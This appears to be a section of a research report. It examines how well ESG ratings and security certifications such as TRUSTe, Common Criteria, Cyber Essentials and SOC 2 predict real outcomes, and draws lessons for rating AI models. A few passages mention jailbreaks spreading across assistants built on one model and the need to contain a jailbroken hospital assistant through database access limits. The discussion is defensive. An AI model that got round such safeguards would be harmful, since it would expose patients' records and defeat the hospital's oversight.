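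On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement between ESG raters, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. With an alternative method, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weight still mattered little. If AI trustworthiness scores follow the same pattern, agreeing on how to test security will bring raters' results closer together than agreeing on how much weight to give it.

### When one opinion colours every category

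A rater that gives a company a good score in one category tends to give it good scores in the others. Berg and colleagues call this the rater effect, and psychologists call it the halo effect. It explained about 15% of the variation in category scores after accounting for which company and category the rater was scoring. Differences between companies on their own explained 22%.

The rater effect limits how much adding categories can improve a rating. Suppose each category score has a random error of 10 points. Averaging 16 categories reduces the typical error to 2.5 points. But if an analyst's good opinion of a company adds 5 points to every category, the average will still be 5 points too high. The information in a rating also grows more slowly than the number of categories. For S&P Global, a tenth of the categories explained 75% of the overall rating.

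One possible cause is that analysts specialise in companies instead of topics, so one analyst's general impression of a company affects its scores in many categories. Another, which S&P Global described to the researchers, is that some raters don't give a good score on an indicator unless the company answers the matching question in their questionnaire. A company that skips many questions therefore loses points in many categories, whatever its conduct. The AI Safety Index's survey may have had a similar effect.

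### Past violations against good policies

A stronger test of the scores compares them with what companies do later. In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2008) did this for KLD, then the rater academics used most. Their data cover 588 American companies between 1991 and 2003. KLD gave each company up to seven environmental "strengths", such as recycling or pollution prevention, and up to seven "concerns", such as regulatory problems or substantial emissions.

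The researchers checked whether these ratings predicted penalties and major spills two years later. For toxic emissions, they used figures from the same year as the rating, which KLD couldn't have seen because regulators took about two years to publish them. They compared companies of similar size in the same industry. The table shows the difference in each outcome associated with one additional concern, before and after adjusting for the company's earlier record on that outcome.

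| Outcome | Average | One more concern | One more concern, given the earlier record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic emissions | (baseline) | Nearly three times as high | 33% higher |
| Value of penalties | $2,040 | $3,450 | $3,064 |
| Penalties per year | 1.06 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Chance of a major spill | 14.0% | 16.6% | 16.1% |

The last column is the harder test because companies that pollute a lot usually continue to do so, and a rater can forecast well from their past record alone. KLD's concerns contained some information beyond that record, although most of their apparent ability to predict emissions disappeared.

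The total number of strengths had no large or significant relation to any of these outcomes. Companies with more strengths also tended to have more concerns (a correlation of 0.25), so a good environmental programme was not a sign of a clean record. Academics often subtract concerns from strengths to get a single score, which weakened the signal from concerns. One point on the combined score was associated with a 43% difference in penalties, compared with 69% for one concern.

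KLD also missed many of the worst polluters. Of the 32 companies with the highest emissions relative to sales, it had flagged 53% for substantial emissions. That is much better than chance, since it flagged about 13% of all cases. It flagged 81% of the companies with the largest total emissions, perhaps because big polluters attract more attention.

These figures come from a working paper and may differ slightly from those in the 2009 journal article. They also cover only one rater, more than twenty years ago. Still, they suggest that an AI buyer should give a developer's past failures under attack more weight than its published safety policies. Raters don't always use such records. Three of the six raters that Berg and colleagues studied had indicators for environmental fines, but the estimated weight of fines was zero in all three ratings.

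### News, lawsuits and ESG funds

Averaging several raters' scores should remove some of their individual errors. With an average correlation of 0.54, the standard formula gives the average of six ratings a reliability of about 0.88. That is a large improvement, but averaging preserves any mistake the raters share, such as rewarding companies for publishing long reports.

Serafeim and Yoon (2022), in *Stock price reactions to ESG news*, tested whether a consensus of raters predicts later news. They matched daily ESG news about thousands of companies, up to 2018, with scores from MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters, according to Mirova's *Stock Price Reactions to ESG News*. The consensus did predict future news, but less well for companies on which the raters strongly disagreed.

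Disagreement between raters makes their average score less reliable. Scores of 70, 72 and 74 average 72, and so do scores of 52, 72 and 92. If the raters' errors are independent, the typical error in the average is about 1 point for the first set and nearly 12 for the second. RiskRubric's planned confidence index for AI models would not reflect this difference, because it counts testers rather than measuring how far apart their scores are.

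News coverage is an imperfect measure of conduct, because journalists write more about famous companies and a good reputation may affect both the scores and the coverage. Records of official violations measure conduct more directly, and the results based on them are less encouraging. *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2022) compared the companies held by 147 American funds that described themselves as ESG funds with those held by 2,428 other funds from the same financial institutions between 2010 and 2018.

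The companies in the ESG funds had more violations of labour and environmental laws and paid more in fines, but they were more likely to disclose their carbon emissions voluntarily. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that ESG scores correlated with how much companies disclosed, but not with their compliance records or actual carbon emissions. A fund manager who picks companies with high scores may therefore be picking the ones that disclose the most.

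This study doesn't test the scores alone, because fund managers also choose shares for other reasons. It is also mainly about companies' track records, whereas Chatterji and colleagues tested forecasts.

*Perceived Corporate Values* (Pegoraro, Rizzo and Zambrana, 2024) offers some evidence on the other side. It uses ESG investors' choices to estimate which companies they considered responsible, after separating out choices made for financial return. When a company's standing with these investors rose, its legal risk was later lower. But this measure is based on what investors bought rather than on raters' scores. The study also found that ESG funds' inflows were highly sensitive to legal trouble among the companies they held, so investors may have paid attention to violations that the scores underweight.

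### Selling the plant

A company can improve its ESG score by selling its dirtiest factory. Suppose it owns two factories, one emitting 900 tonnes of pollution a year and the other 100. Selling the first cuts the company's own emissions by 90%, but the two factories still emit 1,000 tonnes in total if the new owner runs the first one the same way.

In *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) found that companies sold polluting plants in response to environmental pressure, but pollution did not decline after the sales. The researchers tracked pollution with data from the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to Gies College of Business (2025), where Xu works. The buyers faced weaker pressure and often had supply or joint-venture relationships with the sellers, so a seller could keep doing business with its old plant.

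After the sales, the sellers talked more about their sustainable policies in conference calls with investors, and they gained higher ESG ratings and lower compliance costs. Duchin and colleagues found most of these effects only when companies sold polluting plants, not clean ones, which makes it less likely that asset sales in general explain the results. They conclude that ESG raters fail to recognise that selling a plant doesn't reduce pollution.

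Companies can also improve what they report without selling anything. *ESG Ratings Management* (Cornaggia) studied what happened when a rater changed its model to put more emphasis on certain criteria. Reported performance on those criteria improved, especially at companies whose investors and customers cared about ESG. The paper found no evidence that these improvements predicted real changes in behaviour. Companies could engage with the rater during the rating process, which gave them a chance to influence the result.

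### Scores that change after the fact

Researchers back-test a score by comparing old scores with later events, so they need the scores that the rater published at the time. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, found widespread changes to the historical scores of Refinitiv, one of the most used ESG raters.

*Rewriting History II* compared two copies of Refinitiv's ESG data, downloaded in September 2018 and September 2020. Liang (2021), in *Discussion of "Rewriting History II"*, reports that 87% of the scores in the sample had gone down, and that Refinitiv often didn't announce its changes. Higher scores were linked to better stock market performance in the rewritten data but not in the original data. Refinitiv was also still rewriting the data, so two researchers who downloaded the "same" scores a year apart could reach different conclusions.

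Revising old scores can make useless scores look predictive, even when the rater has good reasons, such as correcting mistakes or applying a new method to earlier years so that users can compare them. Suppose a rater gives 50 companies a high score and 50 a low score in 2015, and 10 companies in each group later have a scandal, so the scores did not predict scandals. In 2020, the rater lowers the 2015 scores of eight of the high-scoring companies that had scandals.

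| | Scandals among high scorers | Scandals among low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Scores as published in 2015 | 10 of 50 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Scores as revised in 2020 | 2 of 42 (5%) | 18 of 58 (31%) |

A researcher who downloads the revised data will find that low scorers were more than six times as likely to have a scandal. No statistical method can reliably correct for the revisions without a copy of the original scores. Anyone who wants to test AI ratings in a few years should therefore save dated copies of the ratings now, along with the exact version of each model tested.

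### The raters' reply

Raters can reasonably say that their scores differ because they measure different things by design. One investor may care mainly about climate change and another about labour rights, and a single score is unlikely to suit both. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon accept this explanation for differences in scope and weight, but they consider disagreement about measurement a problem because raters ought to base their scores on facts that others can check.

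Raters who measure financial risk can also object to some of the tests above, because a company that sells a polluting plant may become less exposed to fines and lawsuits. The sellers in the study by Duchin and colleagues did have lower compliance costs, so their higher ratings could be correct as measures of financial risk even though the pollution continued. A fairer test of such a score would check whether it predicts penalties, lawsuits or other losses. KLD's concerns do predict penalties, but its strengths don't.

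ESG scores can still be informative when raters disagree. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that the ratings contain a signal despite the noise, particularly for the relationship between ESG scores and stock returns. They oppose standardising the ratings because companies could learn to manipulate a fixed measure and raters would have little reason to look for a better one.

### What European regulators now require

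The European Union regulates ESG raters mainly through transparency, under its ESG Ratings Regulation, which has applied since July 2, 2026. According to *ESG Ratings Regulation*, by Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, the law aims to make ratings more transparent, comparable and reliable, and the European Securities and Markets Authority directly supervises the raters.

Raters established in the EU need the authority's authorisation and must disclose their methods and sources of information, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Regulation on environmental, social and governance rating activities published* (2024). The regulation also covers conflicts of interest. A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities published* (2026) describes two sets of detailed rules from July. One specifies what raters must disclose to the public, users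 and the companies they rate, and the other how they must separate ratings from their other business.

These disclosures should make differences in scope and weight much easier to see, and help investors tell whether a score is about harm or financial risk. They will help less with differences in measurement unless raters reveal enough for outsiders to check individual indicators. The regulation doesn't appear to require raters to regularly publish how their scores compare with companies' later conduct, whereas American credit rating agencies must publish how their ratings compare with later defaults.

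Britain is following more slowly. Its Financial Conduct Authority published final rules on November 3, 2026, and from June 29, 2028, ESG raters will need its authorisation to operate there, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA brings ESG ratings providers under scope for first time* (2026).

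## Security certifications: from misleading seals to measurable protection

Certifiers have graded the security of websites, chips and companies for decades. Their record is a closer comparison for AI scores than credit or ESG ratings, because certified systems face attackers who look for whatever the certifier didn't check.

### A seal that marked the worse websites

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, which charged them up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked whether those sites deserved more trust than others by comparing TRUSTe's member list with results from SiteAdvisor, a company whose programs visited websites automatically. The programs gave each sign-up form a fresh email address and counted the messages that followed. They also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer and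 looked for spyware.

The comparison covered about half a million popular sites, including some with a rival privacy seal from BBBOnLine.

| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |

Edelman found that sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference was still significant among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, and after adjusting for popularity and type of site. This suggests that the gap wasn't only because complex sites have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

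Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which the parties with the most to hide are the most eager to take part. Suppose there are 900 honest sites and 100 dishonest ones. Honest sites need a seal less, so only 10% of them apply, compared with 40% of the dishonest ones. The certifier approves every honest applicant and rejects half of the dishonest ones.

| | Honest | Dishonest | Share dishonest |
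|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 90 | 20 | 18% |
| Not certified | 810 | 80 | 9% |

A visitor should trust the certified sites less, even though the certifier approved every honest applicant and rejected half of the dishonest ones. A seal is evidence of honesty only if honest sites get it more often than dishonest ones. In this example, the certifier would have to reject more than three quarters of the dishonest applicants for that to be true.

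TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims could be true even if the seal were uninformative, as the example shows. A better argument was that TRUSTe's purpose was to hold sites to standards of privacy and informed consent. Its rules didn't limit how many emails a site could send or what its downloads could contain, so SiteAdvisor was testing things TRUSTe had never promised to check. Edelman replies that users took the seal as a sign of good practice in general.

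Edelman served on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, which had a commercial interest in showing that the seals didn't work. But TRUSTe's enforcement record also looks weak. By Edelman's count, TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

The membership also got worse over time. By SiteAdvisor's later tests, 1.8% of the sites that had the seal in January 2000 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the sites that had it in January 2006. (The 5.4% in the table covers only popular sites.) Reputable early members had given the seal a good name, which made it more valuable to sites without a good reputation of their own.

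BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory record on complaints. Its members did better than average, but only three of their sites were untrustworthy, and a result that good would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The extra checking was slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates. It later closed the programme to new applicants. Its Reliability seal involved less scrutiny and had about 50,000 members, who were somewhat less trustworthy.

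### Who decides what a laboratory tests

Common Criteria is a much more demanding scheme. It is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. Certification can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The vendor first writes a security target, which specifies the product and the security requirements it should meet, often starting from a protection profile, a template for one type of product. An independent laboratory then checks the product against the security target, and a government-backed body issues the certificate. The evaluation assurance level (EAL) reflects how thoroughly the laboratory checked the vendor's claims, so a high level doesn't necessarily mean the claims were ambitious. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) reports that European protection profiles let customers choose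 among assurance levels, while American ones fix a minimum set of requirements for each technology.

A product can therefore be certified against a threat that its buyers don't face. According to a study cited in *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a version of Windows got an EAL4 certificate on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile. That certificate is little evidence that a computer connected to the internet is secure. A hospital's AI assistant could similarly do well in an evaluation that assumed patients would never try to mislead it.

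The vendor also chooses and pays the laboratory, as bond issuers do with credit rating agencies. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) points out that this rewards laboratories for asking fewer questions. The government body is supposed to prevent that by reviewing the laboratory's report and withdrawing the licences of poor laboratories. But Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and strict laboratories complained of losing business.

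Removing the payment wouldn't be enough. Under the Orange Book, the American scheme that preceded Common Criteria, the National Security Agency evaluated products itself. Yet a panelist in the National Academies' *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) said of one of the scheme's levels that "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't".

### Certified parts in insecure systems

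One of Murdoch and colleagues' two banking examples is the Ingenico i3300, a terminal on which shoppers type their card PINs. It was sold as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation, and the protection profile required such terminals to resist devices that capture PINs. But the researchers found that the i3300 was trivial to tamper with, and criminals were already attacking it in similar ways.

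The researchers asked for the evaluation report but were refused a copy, and they couldn't find out which laboratory had written it. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government body had reviewed the work. The British banking association that ran the scheme called such terminals "Common Criteria evaluated" instead of "certified", a difference few shopkeepers would have noticed.

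The other example is the IBM 4758, a device that banks used to protect encryption keys. Its hardware earned the highest level under FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic equipment. But the evaluation didn't cover the software that enforced the banks' rules about who could extract a key. Researchers found a way to extract keys through that software without tampering with the hardware.

The Ware Report, which a US defence task force produced in 1970, had already recommended certifying a system's design, then certifying each installation, including the staff's procedures, and recertifying periodically. Murdoch and colleagues note that Common Criteria and FIPS 140 cover only the design. Most AI scores likewise don't cover the hospital's own installation of the model.

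### The ROCA flaw

In 2017, researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how certain Infineon chips generated encryption keys. It allowed attackers to recover private keys. The chips, used in many products including Estonia's national identity cards, had passed Common Criteria evaluations at high assurance levels.

The certificates didn't help much with finding the affected products either. In June 2017, an Austrian e-health provider's incident report went to every EU member state. It named two vulnerable products, neither Estonian. Janovsky and colleagues later traced those products' certificates to the chips inside them and found more than a hundred other certificates referring to the same chips. Estonia's card was not among them, because it used a different certified chip with the same faulty software library. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before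 local elections in which people could vote online with their cards.

AI products also share components. A new jailbreak that works on a popular model may work on dozens of assistants built on it. A hospital can't tell whether its own assistant is affected unless it knows the exact model and version, so a certificate for an AI product would be more useful if it listed both.

### Do higher assurance levels mean fewer flaws?

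ROCA is only one case, so it can't show whether the levels predict anything. Janovsky and colleagues tested this on a large scale by collecting 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates and using software to match the products with the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known security flaws. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the matches by hand and found that 89% were correct.

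They then compared assurance levels with the flaws that became public while each certificate was valid. The table gives rank correlations, where a negative number means products with more scrutiny did better.

| What the laboratory checked | Number of flaws | Average severity of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Assessment of vulnerabilities | −0.08 | −0.34 |
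| Coverage of the developer's tests | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Scope of configuration management (tracking of versions and changes) | −0.07 | −0.35 |

A higher assurance level was almost unrelated to the number of known flaws, but it was associated with less severe ones. This is useful to buyers because one severe flaw can do more damage than several minor ones. Vulnerability assessment, in which evaluators look for weaknesses, had a slightly stronger association with severity than the overall level, but the difference is too small to mean much.

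The near-zero correlation for the number of flaws doesn't prove that the levels are useless. Only 362 of the 5,356 certificates had any matched flaw, so most products tied at zero. Popular products also attract more researchers, so a widely used firewall could have more known flaws than an obscure one that is less secure. Janovsky and colleagues left smart cards out of this analysis because smart card makers mostly don't report flaws through the public database, which contained only two distinct flaws for the whole category. The study also has no comparison group of similar uncertified products, so it can't show whether certification itself makes products safer.

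About 41% of the flaws that Janovsky and colleagues linked to certified products were public before the product got its certificate. The researchers also read 25 updates to certificates for products with known flaws. One update fixed three flaws three years after certification, although all three were already public when the product was certified. In several others, a flaw was described as outside the scope of the evaluation, and the reasons were in a document that outsiders can't read.

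### Britain's five basic controls

The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 with a narrower aim, to stop common, low-skill attacks from the internet. It requires five controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on who can use what, protection against malicious software, and prompt installation of security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body verifies its answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, independent testers also check a sample of its systems.

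*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, tested whether the controls would work. The team drew 200 flaws at random from 10,488 made public in the two years before 2015. They studied four small and medium-sized British businesses: a finance firm, a specialist scientific firm, a web developer and a hotel business. They reviewed the networks and settings and interviewed staff, but didn't attack the businesses' systems because an attack might have disrupted their work. Two researchers independently judged whether the controls would stop an attacker from exploiting each flaw.

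Of the 200 flaws, 137 applied to at least one of the businesses.

| With all five controls in place | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully mitigated | 95 | 69.3% |
| Partly mitigated | 40 | 29.2% |
| Not mitigated | 2 | 1.5% |

The results were similar across the four businesses, with 62% to 72% of flaws fully mitigated. Installing updates helped most often. Of the 40 partly mitigated flaws, 38 depended on another company releasing a fix, so a business could follow every rule and still be exposed while it waited.

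The *Cyber Essentials Impact Evaluation*, published by DSIT, the department responsible for the scheme, cites earlier work by the same research group as showing that the controls mitigate 99% of vulnerabilities from the internet. In the published article, the figure is close to 99% only if partial mitigation counts as success.

The test also favours the scheme. Such and colleagues considered only flaws that attackers can exploit remotely with widely available tools, which are the flaws the controls target. They left out phishing, dishonest employees and targeted attacks, and assumed that the businesses would apply the controls almost perfectly. The result is good evidence that the controls can block the attacks they are designed for, but it doesn't measure the share of real attacks that certified companies avoid.

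Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, instead reconstructed 45 real breaches and identified where the controls could have protected the victims. This avoids choosing flaws that suit the scheme, but a sample of breaches includes only attacks that succeeded, so it can't show how many others the controls stopped.

### What the insurance claims show

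Insurance claims come closer to measuring outcomes. According to DSIT, figures for 2022 suggest that organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer claims than those with the same policy but no certificate. In a 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, put the difference at 92% and said the government could now "prove" that the scheme improves security.

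The figures don't prove that, because organisations choose whether to get certified. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate, a group small enough that it could easily be unusual. In DSIT's surveys, organisations that had been certified rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for those that never had. Most certified organisations thought it highly likely that they would have used the controls anyway, and 76% had taken precautions beyond those the scheme requires.

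Suppose certification does nothing, and certified organisations make fewer claims only because careful organisations are more likely to get certified. Even if every careful organisation got certified and no careless one did, careless organisations would have to claim five times as often as careful ones to explain an 80% difference, and 12.5 times as often to explain a 92% difference. Some careless organisations surely do get certified, so the real gap would have to be larger still. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the controls account for some of the difference.

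In DSIT's survey, 35% of respondents said they first got certified mainly because a government contract required it. Insurers could compare these organisations' claims before and after certification with those of similar companies that had no such contracts. This would be a better test because it would remove much of the difference in attitude between the two groups.

*Mind the security gap* notes high-profile attacks on British organisations that held a certificate at the time. These attacks show that the scheme doesn't guarantee protection, but such attacks would occur even if it worked very well. If 5% of uncertified organisations had a serious incident each year and the controls prevented 80% of them, about 310 of the 31,000 certified organisations would still have one.

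### Ratings from the outside

Bitsight and SecurityScorecard rate companies' security without their cooperation, by scanning the internet for problems such as outdated software, badly configured servers and infected computers. These scans resemble red teaming more than an audit does, because an attacker can see the same problems. The ratings also avoid adverse selection, since companies don't apply for them.

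In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015) trained a program on 258 externally measurable features of organisations' networks and tested it against reports of later security incidents. It flagged 90% of the organisations that had an incident and 10% of those that didn't. This separates the two groups well, but most warnings could still be false. If 2% of organisations have an incident in a year, the program will correctly flag 1.8% of all organisations and wrongly flag 9.8%, so only about one in six of those it flags will have an incident. Some of the researchers also had a commercial interest in the method, having founded a security-rating company that FICO, the credit-scoring firm, later bought.

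Most other evidence comes from the raters or their partners. In 2022, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared Bitsight's data on 365,000 organisations with records of cyber incidents and found statistically significant correlations for 14 measures, including the overall rating. Bitsight promotes the result in its marketing. In a sample that large, even a correlation of 0.004 would be significant, so buyers also need to know how strong the correlations are.

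SecurityScorecard has said that companies it grades F are 13.8 times as likely to suffer a breach as those it grades A. If 0.5% of A companies were breached in a year, only about 7% of F companies would be. That difference is still large enough to matter to an insurer with thousands of customers. SecurityScorecard sets its weights using past breaches, so a fair test would use only breaches that happened after it set them. Companies also differ in how often they discover and report breaches, so a company with poor monitoring could look safe.

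### What a SOC 2 report attests

Business customers in the United States often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report. In it, an accounting firm gives its opinion on the supplier's controls over security and, if the supplier chooses, related matters such as privacy. The supplier describes its own system and controls. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, typically three to twelve months.

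A favorable report means the supplier did what it said it would, as far as the auditor's samples show. An auditor might confirm, for example, that the supplier reviews employees' access to patient data every quarter. But the report doesn't give a success rate for attacks, and a hospital shouldn't expect it to cover jailbreaks unless the system description mentions them.

Even this limited assurance depends on the auditor doing the work. In spring 2026, anonymous posts under the name DeepDelver accused Delve, a start-up that uses AI to help companies pass such audits, of faking that work. In *Delve*, DeepDelver cited a leaked spreadsheet and reports, and said that Delve hosted pages listing security measures its clients had never put in place. Corporate Compliance Insights reported the allegation that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by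 MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) adds that, according to the posts, the supposedly American auditors were fronts for foreign certification mills. Some of Delve's clients handle Americans' health data.

Delve's founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, deny the allegations. They said publicly that the posts mixed fabricated claims with selective screenshots and were part of a malicious attacker's smear campaign. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the company said the reports were similar because they used standard industry templates. Infinity Compliance, a less established source, reports that Kaushik also apologised for operational gaps during rapid growth and offered customers new audits and security tests for free.

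The Tech and Inc. presented the fraud claims as allegations and did not establish that they were true. After the allegations, the start-up investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, and Inc. named three clients, Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, that had announced they were moving to rivals. Neither proves fraud, since an investor or client might leave simply to protect its own reputation.

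Delve's explanation is plausible for shared wording, because auditors do reuse standard text. It would be much less plausible for identical test results, because audits of hundreds of companies should find at least some lapses, and those lapses should vary by company. Anyone with the full set of reports could count and compare the lapses, but a customer who sees only one supplier's report can't, and a fabricated report would look just like a real one to that customer.

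### Why narrow checks did better

Cyber Essentials has better evidence behind it than the TRUSTe seal or the overall Common Criteria level, although its requirements are much more modest. One reason is that an outsider can check whether those requirements are met. It is easy to verify that a computer has the latest security update, while two honest auditors could disagree about whether a company is trustworthy. Checkable requirements also leave vendors less room to choose a flattering scope or a lenient laboratory.

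The five controls are also directly connected to the outcome. For example, attackers often use known flaws, which updates remove. Broad management standards largely let companies choose their own controls. DSIT surveyed 53 organisations that held ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, but not Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five basic controls. ISO/IEC 42001 takes a similar approach to AI, so its certificates may leave similar gaps.

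The comparison isn't entirely fair to the broader schemes. Common Criteria covers products that skilled attackers may target for years, while Cyber Essentials deals with attackers who try the same tools on thousands of companies and move on when they fail. Some of the benefit to certified organisations may even come from attackers moving on to uncertified ones. A short list of controls does little to stop a patient attacker, who can look for weaknesses the list doesn't cover.

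This is harder with AI models, because training against known jailbreaks doesn't remove a weakness as cleanly as a software update does. Narrow requirements are therefore easiest to verify when they apply to the system around the model. The hospital could require its supplier to configure the records database so that the assistant can retrieve only the logged-in patient's file. A tester could check this in an afternoon by trying to retrieve other patients' files with the assistant's credentials. If the restriction works, a jailbroken assistant still can't reach those files through the database, whatever grade the model has. The hospital would need separate tests for dangerous medical advice, which no database setting can prevent.
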